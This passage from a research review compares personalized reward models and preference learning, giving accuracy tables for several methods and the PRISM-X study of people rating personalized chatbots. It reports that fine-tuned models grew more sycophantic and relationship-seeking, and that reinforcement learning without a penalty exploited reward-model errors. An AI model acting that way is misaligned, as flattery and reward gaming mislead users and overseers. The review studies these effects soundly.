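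If the shared part has S values and each of N people has k weights of their own, the total number of comparisons must then be well above S + kN. That is k + S/N per person, the same form as in the other results:

| Model | Values for each user | Shared values | Comparisons per user, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table of rank r | r | rI | r + rI/N |
| Ideal points | d | d(d + 1)/2 | d + d²/N |
| PAL with a linear network | K | About d² + dK | K + (d² + dK)/N |

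More people reduce the second part of each requirement but not the first.

The advice to ask one question per rater can be consistent with this because Barreto and colleagues draw raters with replacement, so the same person can come up many times. In a finite population, a long enough series of single questions eventually gives many answers from everyone. In an infinite population, nobody would come up twice, but the number of user weights would also be infinite and the limit for trained models would guarantee nothing.

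Barreto and colleagues also describe a way to keep the users' weights out of the count, by treating adaptation as part of the model. Before the model predicts a person's comparison, it receives a few others from the same person and fits the weights to them. If adaptation uses ten comparisons, each rater must supply at least 11 comparisons instead of one. This suggests collecting slightly more comparisons from each person than adaptation needs and spending the rest of the budget on more people.

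All these counts assume that the model starts with no information about users. Prior knowledge can reduce them, and in one test *P-GenRM*'s accuracy stopped rising after three comparisons per user.

### Which people and which questions

A large number of people is not enough if they are all alike. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) studies reward-feature models that keep learning from a fixed set of users. Its key condition is that the users' weights together cover every direction in the feature space that could change which response is best for someone. If this condition holds, a simple learner's total shortfall from choosing the wrong responses stays below a fixed limit. Otherwise, the shortfall grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds. The theory also assumes that each user's best response is better than the second best by some minimum amount.

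For a fixed set of users, the condition may be hard to violate, because a feature that none of them cares about cannot change any of their choices. But if no training user cares about formality, the comparisons don't train the model to represent it, and adjusting the weights for a new user who does care about it cannot add the missing feature.

The type of question matters too. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) assumes that people's scores follow a multivariate normal distribution and that the data don't record who made each choice. It proves that, under these assumptions, pairwise comparisons cannot reveal how the scores are correlated, for instance whether people who like response a also tend to like b. With three responses, the comparisons give three win rates, but the averages and correlations contain four unknown numbers. Asking people to pick the best of three responses solves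 the problem. Recording who made each choice is another solution, because several choices by the same person show which preferences go together.

The average score is one candidate for the shared quality signal. Even labeled comparisons may not reveal it if each person answers only once, because a single answer doesn't show how strongly that person feels. In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) study what happens when the same person compares the same pair on the same task several times. They prove that on the order of log(1/Δ) repetitions are necessary and sufficient to rank AI models whose average scores differ by at least Δ.

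The obvious method needs many more, on the order of 1/Δ². It estimates each person's lead from their win rate and cuts off estimates outside the possible range, which biases the average. One of Aiyer and Shao's solutions estimates the lead from W wins in n repetitions as

H_W − H_(n−W), where H_k = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k and H_0 = 0.

If the true lead is 2, this estimate averages 1.63 with five repetitions, 1.87 with ten and 1.98 with twenty. The remaining error shrinks exponentially, so the required number of repetitions grows only logarithmically. Another of their methods randomizes how many answers it uses, so it needs only a constant number per person on average, though occasionally it needs many more.

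Public data fall short of even these modest numbers. LM Arena, a site where visitors vote on pairs of chatbot responses, had collected 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024, an average of fewer than three each, and those votes were not repetitions of one comparison. The proofs also assume that a person's choices are independent given that person's scores. Repeating a comparison may violate this assumption, because someone who sees the same two responses again may remember their first choice.

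Shared reward features could reduce the need for repeated questions, because different pairs with similar feature differences act like repetitions of the same question. This works only if the features describe people's preferences correctly. Aiyer and Shao, by contrast, assume no connection between one person's scores on different tasks, or between different people's scores.

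## How well the models predict people they were not trained on

In theory, a few comparisons from a new person can be enough to fit that person's weights. Researchers test this by adapting a trained model to a few comparisons from each unseen user and measuring how well it predicts that user's remaining comparisons. A pooled reward model is the natural baseline because it needs no data from a new user.

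### Simulated users

Lee and colleagues tested Variational Reward Factorization, which infers a user's weights from a probability distribution, on three datasets. For PersonalLLM, they used 1,000 seen users with 45 training comparisons each and 1,000 unseen users with nine adaptation comparisons each. They ran every test with five random seeds, which changed the data splits and the models' starting values. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of accuracy over the seeds.

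| Simulated users | Pooled, seen | Pooled, unseen | Variational Reward Factorization, seen | Variational Reward Factorization, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most diverse | 90.3 ± 0.3 | 90.5 ± 0.4 | 95.6 ± 0.4 | 95.1 ± 0.3 |
| Moderately diverse | 91.1 ± 0.4 | 91.0 ± 0.3 | 95.5 ± 0.1 | 94.7 ± 0.2 |
| Least diverse | 94.8 ± 0.2 | 94.6 ± 0.4 | 96.8 ± 0.0 | 96.4 ± 0.2 |

For unseen users, the personalized model outperforms the pooled model by 4.6 points in the most diverse population, where it makes about half as many errors, and by 1.8 points in the least diverse one.

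The other personalized models in this test did worse than the pooled model for unseen users. PReF, for example, looked successful for the most diverse seen users, at 94.4%, but reached only 81.1% for unseen users, more than nine points below the pooled model.

LoRe scored 88.6% for the same unseen users, 1.9 points below the pooled model. When Bose and colleagues, who developed LoRe, tested it with the same numbers of users and comparisons, it beat the pooled model by 6.9 points. One difference is that Bose and colleagues used the frozen features of an existing reward model, while Lee and colleagues retrained all of a small, 0.6-billion-parameter language model. A design's advantage over pooling evidently depends a good deal on how researchers train both models.

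In *CoPL*, Choi, Cho and colleagues (2025) studied many more users, with fewer comparisons from each. They simulated 10,000 users for training, who each judged 8 or 16 pairs from a shared set of 25,993. Their method connects each user to the responses they preferred or rejected. A neural network repeatedly updates each user's vector from the connected responses, and each response's vector from the connected users. Two users who never judged the same pair can therefore influence each other's vectors through other users.

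The user's vector then selects one of eight small sets of extra weights for a language model that scores responses. Another set is the same for everyone. A new user's vector is a weighted average of the vectors of training users who preferred some of the same responses. Training users get more weight if their predicted choices match the new user's actual choices. Computing this average requires no further training, but it works only if the new user judges responses that training users have also judged.

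The next table shows accuracy for 100 unseen users, with standard deviations over three seeds. Poddar and colleagues built the user types from GPT-4's ratings of helpfulness, honesty and other qualities. As an upper reference, the last column shows the accuracy of separate reward models for each type, which had access to all of that type's judgments.

| Simulated users | Comparisons from each new user | Pooled | PAL | CoPL | Separate model for each type |
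|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two types | 8 | 62.8 ± 0.6 | 59.8 ± 0.7 | 63.9 ± 0.5 | 64.7 ± 1.1 |
| Four types | 16 | 55.7 ± 0.6 | 57.1 ± 0.2 | 61.6 ± 0.1 | 61.3 ± 0.4 |

CoPL gains 1.1 points over the pooled model with two types of user and 6.0 points with four. For users seen in training, Choi and colleagues report that the pooled model in the two-type setting was right on 74.5% of the pairs the types agreed about and 49.9% of the pairs they disagreed about. The types disagreed about roughly half of the pairs, so knowing the user could help only with that half.

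The connections between users and responses were more informative than the text. Without reading any text, the neural network correctly predicted 85% of held-out choices with two user types and 90% with four, as long as both responses were already connected to other users. On new responses, the text-based reward model reached only 64% and 63% for the same users. The separate model for each type did about as badly, so the main difficulty was judging new text rather than identifying the user's type. Choi and colleagues suspect that their language models, with 2 and 7 billion parameters, were too small to detect subtle differences between responses.

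### Real users

The gains are much smaller for real people. Lee and colleagues and Cai and colleagues both split the 40 workers in TL;DR into 20 seen and 20 unseen users. They trained on 150 comparisons from each seen worker and adapted to 50 from each unseen one. On PRISM, Lee and colleagues used 623 seen and 623 unseen participants, with about nine comparisons each for training or adaptation. Cai and colleagues split 1,287 PRISM participants into seen and unseen halves. Unseen participants had about six conversations each on average, and the models adapted to half of them.

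The table compares Variational Reward Factorization and Meta Reward Modeling, which learns a starting point for the user weights. The Variational Reward Factorization results are averages over five seeds, and the Meta Reward Modeling results are averages over 20 random splits.

| Dataset and personalized model | Pooled, seen | Pooled, unseen | Personalized, seen | Personalized, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
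| TL;DR, Variational Reward Factorization | 61.5 ± 0.6 | 60.4 ± 0.6 | 63.3 ± 1.1 | 62.4 ± 1.1 |
| PRISM, Variational Reward Factorization | 60.0 ± 0.7 | 60.2 ± 0.9 | 62.1 ± 0.6 | 61.6 ± 0.5 |
| TL;DR, Meta Reward Modeling | 68.1 ± 1.1 | 68.2 ± 0.8 | 69.0 ± 1.1 | 69.5 ± 0.8 |
| PRISM, Meta Reward Modeling | 64.3 ± 0.5 | 64.2 ± 0.6 | 64.8 ± 0.4 | 64.9 ± 0.4 |

The figures for Meta Reward Modeling come from a version that seems to use the same frozen features as the pooled model. A version with newer features reached 69.8% on TL;DR and 65.2% on PRISM for unseen users, but part of the improvement comes from the newer features.

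For unseen users, Variational Reward Factorization gains 4.6 points on the most diverse PersonalLLM users, 2.0 on TL;DR and 1.4 on PRISM. Personalization removes 48% of the pooled model's errors on PersonalLLM, but only 5% on TL;DR and 4% on PRISM. Meta Reward Modeling gains 1.3 points on TL;DR and 0.7 on PRISM.

These gains are probably too consistent to be due to the random seeds, since they are averages over many runs. But the runs reuse the same people in different splits. TL;DR has only 40 workers, so its results are limited evidence of how well the methods would work in a large population.

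The personalized models did almost as well for unseen users as for seen ones, and sometimes slightly better. One reason is that personalization improved predictions only a little even for seen users. Another is that, on PRISM, the unseen participants supplied about as many comparisons as the seen ones.

Several things could explain the drop from simulated to real users. Simulated PersonalLLM users always choose consistently, unlike real people, and each comparison is between a user's best and worst of eight responses. Real people may also agree with one another more than simulated users do. The TL;DR workers that Dong and colleagues studied mostly agreed. It is hard to say how much a perfect personalized model could gain on PRISM, because the participants had their own conversations and so rarely judged the same responses.

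### How much of the improvement is personal?

Cai and colleagues took their features from an existing reward model, which scored 59.5% on unseen PRISM participants before any further training. Fitting a pooled model to the seen participants' comparisons raised this to 64.2%, and personalization raised it to 64.9%. This suggests that 4.7 of the 5.4 points gained came from learning what the participants had in common. On TL;DR, the pooled step added 5.6 points and personalization added 1.3.

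The choice of base model also matters more than personalization. The two pooled models in the table differ by four points on PRISM and nearly eight on TL;DR, more than any gain from personalization. The studies selected and averaged their data somewhat differently, but a large part of the gap probably comes from the base models. Cai and colleagues used features from a reward model with 8 billion parameters, while Lee and colleagues' base model had 0.6 billion.

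Splitting the score into shared features and user weights did not by itself beat the pooled model on PRISM. LoRe, which does little more than this, scored 59.7% on unseen participants in Lee and colleagues' study, 0.5 points below the pooled model, and 63.1% in Cai and colleagues' study, 1.1 points below. On TL;DR, it scored 0.6 points above the pooled model in both studies. When Lee and colleagues replaced Variational Reward Factorization's special loss with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, its score on unseen PRISM participants fell to 58.1%, two points below the pooled model. Meta Reward Modeling without its learned starting point also scored below the pooled model, at 63.1%.

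PAL, which represents each user as a mixture of prototypes, does not reliably beat the pooled model either. In Lee and colleagues' tests on unseen users, it beat the pooled model by 0.6 points on PRISM and 0.2 on TL;DR, but lost by 1.2 on the most diverse PersonalLLM users. In Cai and colleagues' tests, it scored 2.8 points below the pooled model on PRISM and 1.5 below on TL;DR.

Some of the gain from a personalized model may come from scoring responses better for everyone. Lee and colleagues varied the number of comparisons from each new PRISM participant from one to nine. Variational Reward Factorization's lead over PAL, its best competitor, was largest with one comparison, at 1.9 points. They attribute this to the shared bases, which let a new user benefit from what the model has learned about others. But a single choice reveals little about a person, so a good part of that lead is probably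 a general improvement rather than personalization.

### Written criteria and similar users

In *P-GenRM*, a language model reads some of the choices in a user's short history and writes a description of the user. It then writes weighted criteria for the current question and scores each response against them, instead of computing a score from user weights. The model is trained first on examples of this reasoning, then with reinforcement learning that rewards correct predictions and criteria that cover the user's stated preferences. A final stage adds harder examples.

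The model can also score the same responses several times and average the scores. Some of these scores can use the preferences of similar users, whom the system finds by sorting all users into 50 clusters.

The main tests used parts of PRISM and Chatbot Arena (later LM Arena) that earlier researchers had selected because personalization seemed likely to matter. The table gives accuracy for models built on Llama 3.1 8B, with standard errors over five runs. These tests measure personalization from a short history, not specifically how well the models predict unseen users.

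| Model | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward model | 67.2 ± 2.1 | 63.3 ± 0.6 |
| P-GenRM, one scoring | 72.7 ± 1.9 | 65.3 ± 0.6 |
| P-GenRM, 32 scorings for the user | 75.6 ± 1.6 | 67.7 ± 0.7 |
| P-GenRM, 16 for the user and 8 for similar users | 75.9 ± 1.7 | 68.1 ± 0.7 |
| P-GenRM, 8 for similar users only | 66.9 ± 1.5 | 57.7 ± 0.9 |

With a single scoring, the gain over the pooled model is 5.5 points on Chatbot Arena and 2.0 on PRISM. Averaging several scorings adds about three more points, but some of this may come from reducing random errors in the language model's judgments rather than from learning about the user. A fairer baseline would average repeated judgments from a generative model that does not see the user's history. Data from similar users is useful when added to a person's own history, but on PRISM, using it alone was worse than using the pooled model.

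The paper tests P-GenRM on new users with LaMP-QA, a dataset that pairs each question with the asker's earlier questions and a list of what the asker wanted from the answer. Six language models answered the questions, and three others scored the answers against the askers' criteria to produce a ranking. P-GenRM's ranking had an average correlation of 0.64 with this one, compared with 0.52 for the Llama model it was built on, without further training, and 0.62 for Qwen3-235B, a much larger general model. The test did not include a pooled reward model for comparison.

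The average lead over Qwen3-235B is 0.02, probably the smallest the test could show. The paper gives one correlation for each of three topics, and each is a value that a single ranking of six items can produce, so each result is probably based on one overall ranking of the six models. If so, the smallest possible change in one topic's correlation would move the average by about 0.02, and the test measures which models write better answers in general more than which answer suits a particular person.

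### Adding responses that nobody has judged

People's judgments are scarce, but developers can generate as many responses as they like. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tries to turn a pool of unjudged responses into training data for each user. The pool contains single responses rather than pairs, so the model has to predict whether a user would like a response without comparing it to another.

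Ordinary reward scores are unsuitable for separating liked responses from disliked ones with a single threshold, because pairwise comparisons determine only the differences between scores for the same prompt. Suppose a model scores the preferred and rejected responses 101 and 100 for one prompt, and 1 and 0 for another. It ranks both pairs correctly, but the rejected response to the first prompt scores far above the preferred response to the second. Centering each pair on zero changes both pairs of scores to 0.5 and −0.5, so a threshold of zero works.

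The method builds on this idea:

1. Train a personalized reward model on the labeled comparisons, with a small penalty on ((r⁺ + r⁻)/2)², where r⁺ and r⁻ are the scores of the preferred and rejected responses. The penalty pulls the middle of each pair toward zero.
2. For each user, fit a rising curve that converts a score into the probability that a response with that score is one the user preferred.
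3. Apply the curve to the unjudged responses. On TL;DR, a response counts as liked if the probability is above 80% and as disliked if it is below 20%. The method ignores the rest.
4. Retrain the model from scratch on the labeled comparisons and the new labels together, then repeat from step 2.

The reward model has the same form as LoRe, with shared features and weights for each user that sum to 1. For an unseen user, only the weights change. The table gives accuracy for unseen users, with standard deviations over five seeds. The HelpSteer2 users are simulated by mixing five rated qualities. The last column shows accuracy with the centering but without the unjudged responses.

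| Dataset | Unseen users | Comparisons from each | Pooled | PerSPL | PerSPL without unjudged responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, least diverse (simulated) | 100 | 9 | 89.0 ± 3.8 | 95.5 ± 0.2 | – |
| HelpSteer2, more mixed tastes (simulated) | 50 | 10 | 63.2 ± 3.8 | 71.2 ± 0.8 | 71.0 ± 0.5 |
| TL;DR, 100 comparisons per seen user (real) | 20 | 50 | 64.3 ± 3.8 | 70.1 ± 0.6 | 69.5 ± 1.0 |
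| TL;DR, 150 comparisons per seen user (real) | 20 | 50 | 65.2 ± 3.1 | 70.3 ± 0.7 | 70.3 ± 0.7 |
| Chatbot Arena (real) | 19 | 12 | 78.1 ± 3.0 | 81.0 ± 2.4 | – |

PerSPL's gain over pooling is 6.5 points on PersonalLLM, 5 to 6 on TL;DR and 2.9 on Chatbot Arena. But the pooled baseline is weak and varies a lot from seed to seed. On HelpSteer2, the baseline scored four points below the existing reward model whose features it used. On TL;DR, Cai and colleagues' pooled model reached 68.2% in a nearly identical test, though with older features. Against that figure, PerSPL's gain would be about two points, close to the gain from Variational Reward Factorization.

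The unjudged responses improved predictions for new users very little, adding 0.6 points on TL;DR with 100 comparisons per seen user and nothing with 150. The gains for seen users were larger, at 1.3 and 1.8 points respectively. One likely reason is that the TL;DR model has only two features and their weights sum to 1, so a single number describes each new user. Fifty comparisons may be enough to estimate that number.

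Centering matters mainly because, without it, training on the unjudged responses can lower accuracy. When Xu and colleagues removed the centering penalty from PerSPL, its accuracy for unseen TL;DR users fell to 62.5% with 150 comparisons per seen user. A model trained on the labeled comparisons alone reached 69.6%.

That plain model also gives a reason for caution when comparing methods. It has the same form as LoRe and used the same labeled data, but it beat the released version of LoRe by 1.3 and 1.9 points in the two TL;DR tests. Changing the training settings for the same design affected results for new users more than the method's main innovation did.

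The unjudged responses helped more with simulated users and noisy labels. After Xu and colleagues reversed a fifth of the PersonalLLM labels, adding unjudged responses raised accuracy from 81.5% to 84.7%, averaged over seen and unseen users. The gain shrank to 0.7 points when all the added responses came from language models that had not written any of the labeled ones.

### Pairs that differ in personal fit

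Most recorded comparisons mix personal taste with general quality, so a pooled model can do well on them. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) tried to keep general quality the same within each pair. They took 2,830 questions from LaMP-QA, each from a different user and with a list of what that user wanted. Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote the preferred response to meet the user's criteria and the rejected one to avoid them. Five people then rated the responses from 1 to 5, and the researchers had the unsatisfactory ones rewritten. The ranges below are the average ratings in three topics: arts, lifestyle and society.

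| Rating | Preferred responses | Rejected responses |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 4.94–4.99 | 4.55–4.72 |
| Relevance | 4.97–4.99 | 4.50–4.63 |
| Helpfulness | 4.89–4.97 | 4.30–4.55 |
| Fit to the user's criteria | 4.84–4.93 | 1.44–1.49 |

The rejected responses are good answers by general standards, but they rate 0.3 to 0.7 points lower than the preferred ones on every general measure. A pooled model can use this gap to help tell the two apart.

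None of the 17 general reward models and language models in the main comparison got more than 76% of the pairs right. Gemini 3 Flash did best, with 72.4% in arts, 75.9% in lifestyle and 75.5% in society. Ma and colleagues did not give these models any information about the user, so the scores measure how often a general standard of quality agrees with a user's criteria. For example, one user wanted advice on communicating with a supervisor, which many people would consider part of a good answer anyway. Ma and colleagues instead interpret the scores as a failure to model personal preferences.

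Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy rose to between 97.8% and 99.1% when it was given the user's actual criteria, so almost all of the remaining difficulty is in finding out what the user wants. Gemini 3 Flash may have had some advantage in both tests because it had written the responses. Several newer models are now more capable, but even they cannot identify a preference that appears nowhere in the input.

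A user's earlier questions contain some of this information, but it is hard to extract. Adding the questions directly to the prompt made general reward models less accurate. Ma and colleagues trained a separate language model to turn the questions into a list of likely criteria. With this list, the reward models recovered the lost accuracy and often did better than with no user information.

Style may also partly reveal which response in a pair is preferred. A simple classifier that used only the frequencies of words such as "the" and "of" picked the preferred response 61% to 65% of the time. Ma and colleagues consider this low enough to rule out a shortcut, but it is well above 50% and about as good as some of the reward models. But paraphrasing every response barely changed the reward models' accuracy, so they probably relied mostly on meaning.

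### What personalization can cost

A model can get better at predicting a person's choices and still get worse in other ways. Dong and colleagues measured losses of up to 20% on safety and reasoning tests, with the largest losses for simulated users with conflicting tastes. Personalization may therefore reduce a model's general ability most for the people who stand to benefit most from it.

Freezing the shared features avoids overwriting what the model has learned but does not guarantee safe rankings. If one feature reflects caution and another directness, a new user who chooses a few direct answers can end up with weights that rank a reckless answer first. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that Meta Reward Modeling enforces no safety constraints. They suggest adding them during training or combining the personal score with a separate safety model shared by all users.

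Personalization can also reduce accuracy on questions where everyone agrees. In Choi and colleagues' test with two types of user, variational preference learning was right on 72.7% of the pairs that both types judged alike, compared with 74.5% for the pooled model. It was only 0.4 percentage points more accurate on the pairs they disagreed about, so its overall accuracy was slightly lower than with no personalization.

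### Choosing among generated answers

A reward model is meant to improve the answers people receive, which pairwise accuracy measures only indirectly. Lee and colleagues had GPT-5 mini write eight answers to each question from unseen PRISM participants, then used each reward model to pick one. GPT-5.1 was given the participant's profile and compared each pick with the pooled model's. Variational Reward Factorization had the highest win rate, even for participants who had supplied only three to five comparisons.

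This test favored the model, however, because the eight answers were written in styles that Lee and colleagues had named after its learned features, so they differed in ways it had learned to detect. The published win rates are also relative to the lowest one in the comparison, which makes it hard to tell how often the personalized pick was better.

Ma and colleagues checked whether a reward model's accuracy on their benchmark predicts the quality of the answers it selects. A small language model wrote 16 answers to each question, and six general reward models each picked one. A larger language model, given the user's criteria, then scored the picks from 0 to 1. The researchers also used each reward model to train the small language model by reinforcement learning and scored the results the same way.

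| Reward model | Benchmark accuracy | Score of selected answers | Score after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 7B | 70.9% | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| Skywork V2 8B | 68.5% | 0.187 | 0.142 |
| Skywork V2 1B | 66.9% | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork V2 3B | 66.8% | 0.190 | 0.093 |
| InternLM2 20B | 65.9% | 0.179 | 0.077 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 54.4% | 0.219 | 0.329 |

The most accurate model on the benchmark also gives the best answers, but the least accurate model comes second on both measures of answer quality. The rank correlation between accuracy and quality is 0.26 for selected answers and 0.37 after reinforcement learning. Ma and colleagues call this strong evidence that the benchmark predicts performance, and both correlations are higher than those for two earlier personalized benchmarks, which are between 0.03 and 0.14. But with six models, a random ordering would reach 0.26 about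 a third of the time and 0.37 about a quarter of the time.

In the reinforcement learning experiments, Ma and colleagues set the penalty for moving away from the starting model to zero, so nothing stopped the language model from exploiting errors in the reward. This may be why training with two of the reward models lowered its scores from an average of 0.136.

In the selection results, the same small language model wrote the candidate answers in every case, so the gap between 0.179 and 0.226 comes from selection. The weaker selectors must often have passed over an answer that suited the user better than the one they chose. None of the six selectors had any information about the user, and a language model, rather than the people who had asked the questions, judged the answers.

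## What people preferred when they tried personalized models

Most of the evidence so far comes from predicting recorded choices, or from formulas and language models acting as judges. In *PRISM-X*, Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues instead let people talk to a model trained on their own preferences. In September 2025, about two years after the original PRISM study, 530 of its 1,500 participants returned. They came from 52 countries and compared four language models without knowing which was which.

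### Training the language model directly

The personalized model used P-DPO, a training method from *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*. It extends direct preference optimization, which needs no separate reward model. The formula for the best language model, which multiplies starting probabilities by e^(r/β), also works backwards, so any trained language model implies a reward:

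r_u(x, y) = β log( π(y | x, u) / π₀(y | x) ).

Here π is the trained model's probability for response y, π₀ is the starting model's, and u identifies the user. If training doubles a response's probability and β is 0.5, its implied reward rises by 0.35.

The user enters as ten soft tokens, which are learned vectors placed in front of the prompt as if they were words. Each user's tokens are a weighted mix of ten sets that everyone shares, so ten weights describe one person. Training adjusts these weights, the shared sets and the language model together to minimize

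Loss = − average of [ α log σ(r_u(x, y⁺) − r_u(x, y⁻)) + (1 − α) log σ(r_0(x, y⁺) − r_0(x, y⁻)) ].

The second term uses a generic user, numbered 0. Every comparison serves as training data for the generic user as well as for the person who made it. Setting α to 0.5 gives the two terms equal weight. Someone who was not in the training data gets the generic user's tokens.

The generic term also determines how the score splits into shared and individual parts, which comparisons alone cannot do. Everyone's comparisons train r_0, so the shared part is a pooled score and the individual deviation is r_u − r_0. For the two equal groups that prefer response 1 with probabilities 0.9 and 0.2, a perfect fit has r_0 score response 1 higher by 0.20, with deviations from that lead of +2.00 and −1.59. The shared part has all the weaknesses of a pooled score, including its dependence on which responses people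 compared.

Li and colleagues first tested their method, P-DPO, on ten Reddit TL;DR workers with invented preferences. Seven always preferred the longer summary and three the shorter one. P-DPO's implied reward ranked 91.0% of these workers' held-out pairs correctly, compared with 58.9% for ordinary direct preference optimization. For the three who preferred short summaries, the language model produced empty ones, the shortest possible. For unseen workers, the two methods tied at about 55%. Dropping the generic term raised accuracy for seen workers to 93.5%, but accuracy for unseen workers then varied widely during training.

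The same two-term loss can train a separate reward model, so *PRISM-X* offers some evidence on whether learning individual preferences from this kind of data leads to better answers. It is weaker evidence about using a personalized reward model to select answers or guide reinforcement learning. P-DPO learns only from recorded responses, which other language models wrote in 2023, whereas in reinforcement learning a reward model would score the language model's own answers. The experiment also didn't test adaptation to new users, because every participant was a seen user.

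### Four models, blind

All four models were versions of Llama 3, an open-weight family from 2024:

- **Base.** The 8-billion-parameter model as released.
- **Pooled.** The same model after ordinary direct preference optimization on everyone's PRISM comparisons.
- **Personalized.** The same model after P-DPO, with the participant's own soft tokens.
- **Prompted.** A model with 8 or 70 billion parameters and a description of the participant in its instructions. Some descriptions contained only demographic facts, while others added the person's stated preferences and a summary of their past choices written by GPT-4o.

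Each participant held four rounds of conversation, one each about anything they liked, their values, a controversial subject and their emotional wellbeing. The original study had not included emotional wellbeing. In each round, they wrote an opening message, saw one response from each of the four models and picked their favorite. They then talked with all four for at least two minutes before ranking them and rating them from 0 to 100.

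In the results table, an odds ratio of 1.46 means people picked a model 1.46 times as often as the base model, after adjusting for technical errors.

| Model | Favorite first response | Odds ratio, first response | Odds ratio, ranked first after talking | Rating compared with base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized | 31.8% | 1.46 | 1.70 | +5.8 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | 1.31 | 1.60 | +4.3 |
| Base | 22.0% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
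| Prompted | 17.7% | 0.80 | 0.80 | −3.6 |

Training on PRISM comparisons clearly helped, but three quarters of the rating gain came from training on everyone's comparisons together. The personalized model's ratings were 1.46 points higher than the pooled model's, a small difference given that ratings typically varied by about 22 points for reasons other than the model, the topic or how generously the person rated in general. When Kirk and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the full rankings, the personalized model beat the pooled one 51% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 49% to 53%. Asked hypothetically, people said they would pay 10 cents a week more for the personalized model.

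Even the 1.46 points may be too high. In about 7% of conversations, a model returned an error message instead of an answer, and the pooled model had the most of these failures. The main analysis corrects for this statistically. Dropping the affected answers, rounds or participants instead shrank the gap to between 0.4 and 0.9 points. The standard error is about 0.7, so a gap of that size could easily be chance.

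The choice of first response is better evidence of an individual effect. The odds ratios for that choice imply that people would pick the personalized model over the pooled one about 53% of the time, and dropping the data with errors does not lower this figure. The difference was of borderline statistical significance, with a p-value of 0.045 before correction for multiple tests and 0.054 after.

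Participants also picked the response that felt most personalized to them. Compared with the base model, the odds ratios were 1.62 for the personalized model, 1.51 for the pooled model and 0.80 for the prompted one. The pooled model seemed almost as personal as the personalized model, even though it had no information about the individual. The prompted model seemed the least personal, despite having an explicit description of the person. In 79% of rounds, people chose the same response as their favorite and as the most personalized, so they may largely have been judging how much they liked the responses.

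The prompted model's poor result is weak evidence about the memory features of current chatbots, which use far stronger models and more carefully designed instructions. The prompted model also gave the shortest responses.

### Longer and more flattering answers

Every model had instructions to write about 50 words, but the fine-tuned models wrote more. Their first responses averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the base model and 262 for the prompted one. Length strongly predicted which response people chose. Even after accounting for differences in style, an extra 100 characters multiplied the odds of being picked by 1.57.

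The next table repeats the comparison with the base model after adjusting for length.

| Model | Odds ratio, first response | Odds ratio, ranked first after talking | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized | 1.14 | 1.19 | +3.3 |
| Pooled | 1.02 | 1.19 | +2.5 |
| Prompted | 0.98 | 1.00 | −2.0 |

The pooled model is a fairer comparison for the personalized model than the base model is, because it had the same training data without the tailoring. After adjusting for length, the personalized and pooled models are equally likely to rank first, and the gap in their ratings halves to 0.7 points. Only the personalized model's small advantage in first responses is unchanged. Kirk and colleagues point out that the personalized model still has an advantage over the base model on all three measures, and take this as a sign that tailoring does more than lengthen answers.

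The adjustment may remove some real quality along with the bias toward length. In full conversations, though not in first responses, length can also be a result of preference as well as a cause, because people may talk longer with a model they already like.

Fine-tuning changed the style of the answers too. GPT-5.4 scored each conversation from 1 to 10 on several traits. The two fine-tuned models scored 0.50 points higher than the other two on sycophancy, which covers flattery and excessive agreement. They scored 0.63 higher on relationship-seeking, which means acting like a friend rather than a tool, and 0.46 higher on giving specific rather than generic content. They were slightly less willing to take a position.

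People preferred responses with these changes. With length and the other traits held constant, each additional point of specificity was associated with a rating 4.9 points higher, each point of sycophancy with 2.2, and each point of relationship-seeking with 1.1. Multiplying these effects by the changes in style gives a rough breakdown of the fine-tuned models' average lead of 6.9 points over the other two. Specificity accounts for about 2.2 points, length for 1.9, sycophancy for 1.1 and relationship-seeking for 0.7. These effects are correlations, but the breakdown suggests that flattery and friendliness contributed more than individual tailoring.

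Personalization does not correct biases that raters share, such as a taste for flattery. The participants judged conversations that lasted minutes, while the harm from a flattering or clingy chatbot would probably take much longer to appear. Kirk and colleagues cite other research in which sycophancy made people less considerate and repeated use of relationship-seeking AI led to emotional attachment.

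### New topics, but no new people

The advantage of fine-tuning was about as large for emotional wellbeing as for the three familiar topics, so the models learned preferences that apply beyond the topics in the training data. The results don't show how well the method would work for new people, who would get the generic tokens. In the simulated Reddit test, those tokens did no better than ordinary pooled training.

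The long delay also makes the test demanding because tastes might have changed since the training data was collected. Participants' daily use of language models rose from 5% to 32% over that time. But when shown the instructions they wrote for an ideal AI in 2023, 92% agreed that these still reflected their preferences. However, people may be less aware of changes in the tastes their choices reveal.

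### How well GPT-4o imitated the participants

Kirk and colleagues also repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant, using the person's demographic details, self-description and stated preferences. In one version, GPT-4o ranked the models after reading the person's four real conversations. In the other, it ranked them after holding its own conversations.

The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's τ. Four models form six pairs, and τ is the number of pairs that two rankings order the same way minus the number they order differently, divided by six. Random rankings average 0. As a benchmark, the researchers measured each participant's own consistency by comparing their ranking with the order implied by their ratings in that round.

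| Comparison with the participant's ranking | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the same order | Same favorite |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o after reading the real conversations | 0.22 | 61% | 40% |
| GPT-4o after its own conversations | 0.11 | 56% | 32% |
| The participant's own ratings | 0.57 | 79% | 69% |

GPT-4o agreed with people much better on the four models' overall strengths, with correlations of 0.98 or more. With only four models, though, a high correlation mostly requires getting the large differences right. The version that read the real conversations ranked the pooled model above the personalized one, the reverse of people's ranking on the comparison that matters most for personalization.

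Simulated users also behaved differently from real ones. When GPT-4o had held its own conversations, it ranked the first model in its input best 45% of the time and the last one only 7%. Real users showed only a mild preference for the last position on the screen. The simulated users mostly discussed familiar subjects such as universal basic income, whereas real users also raised abortion, immigration and recent news. Simulated users flattered the models far more, scoring 3.4 for sycophancy compared with 1.2 for real users. Flattery from a real user made a model's reply more sycophantic, but flattery from a simulated user made it slightly less so.

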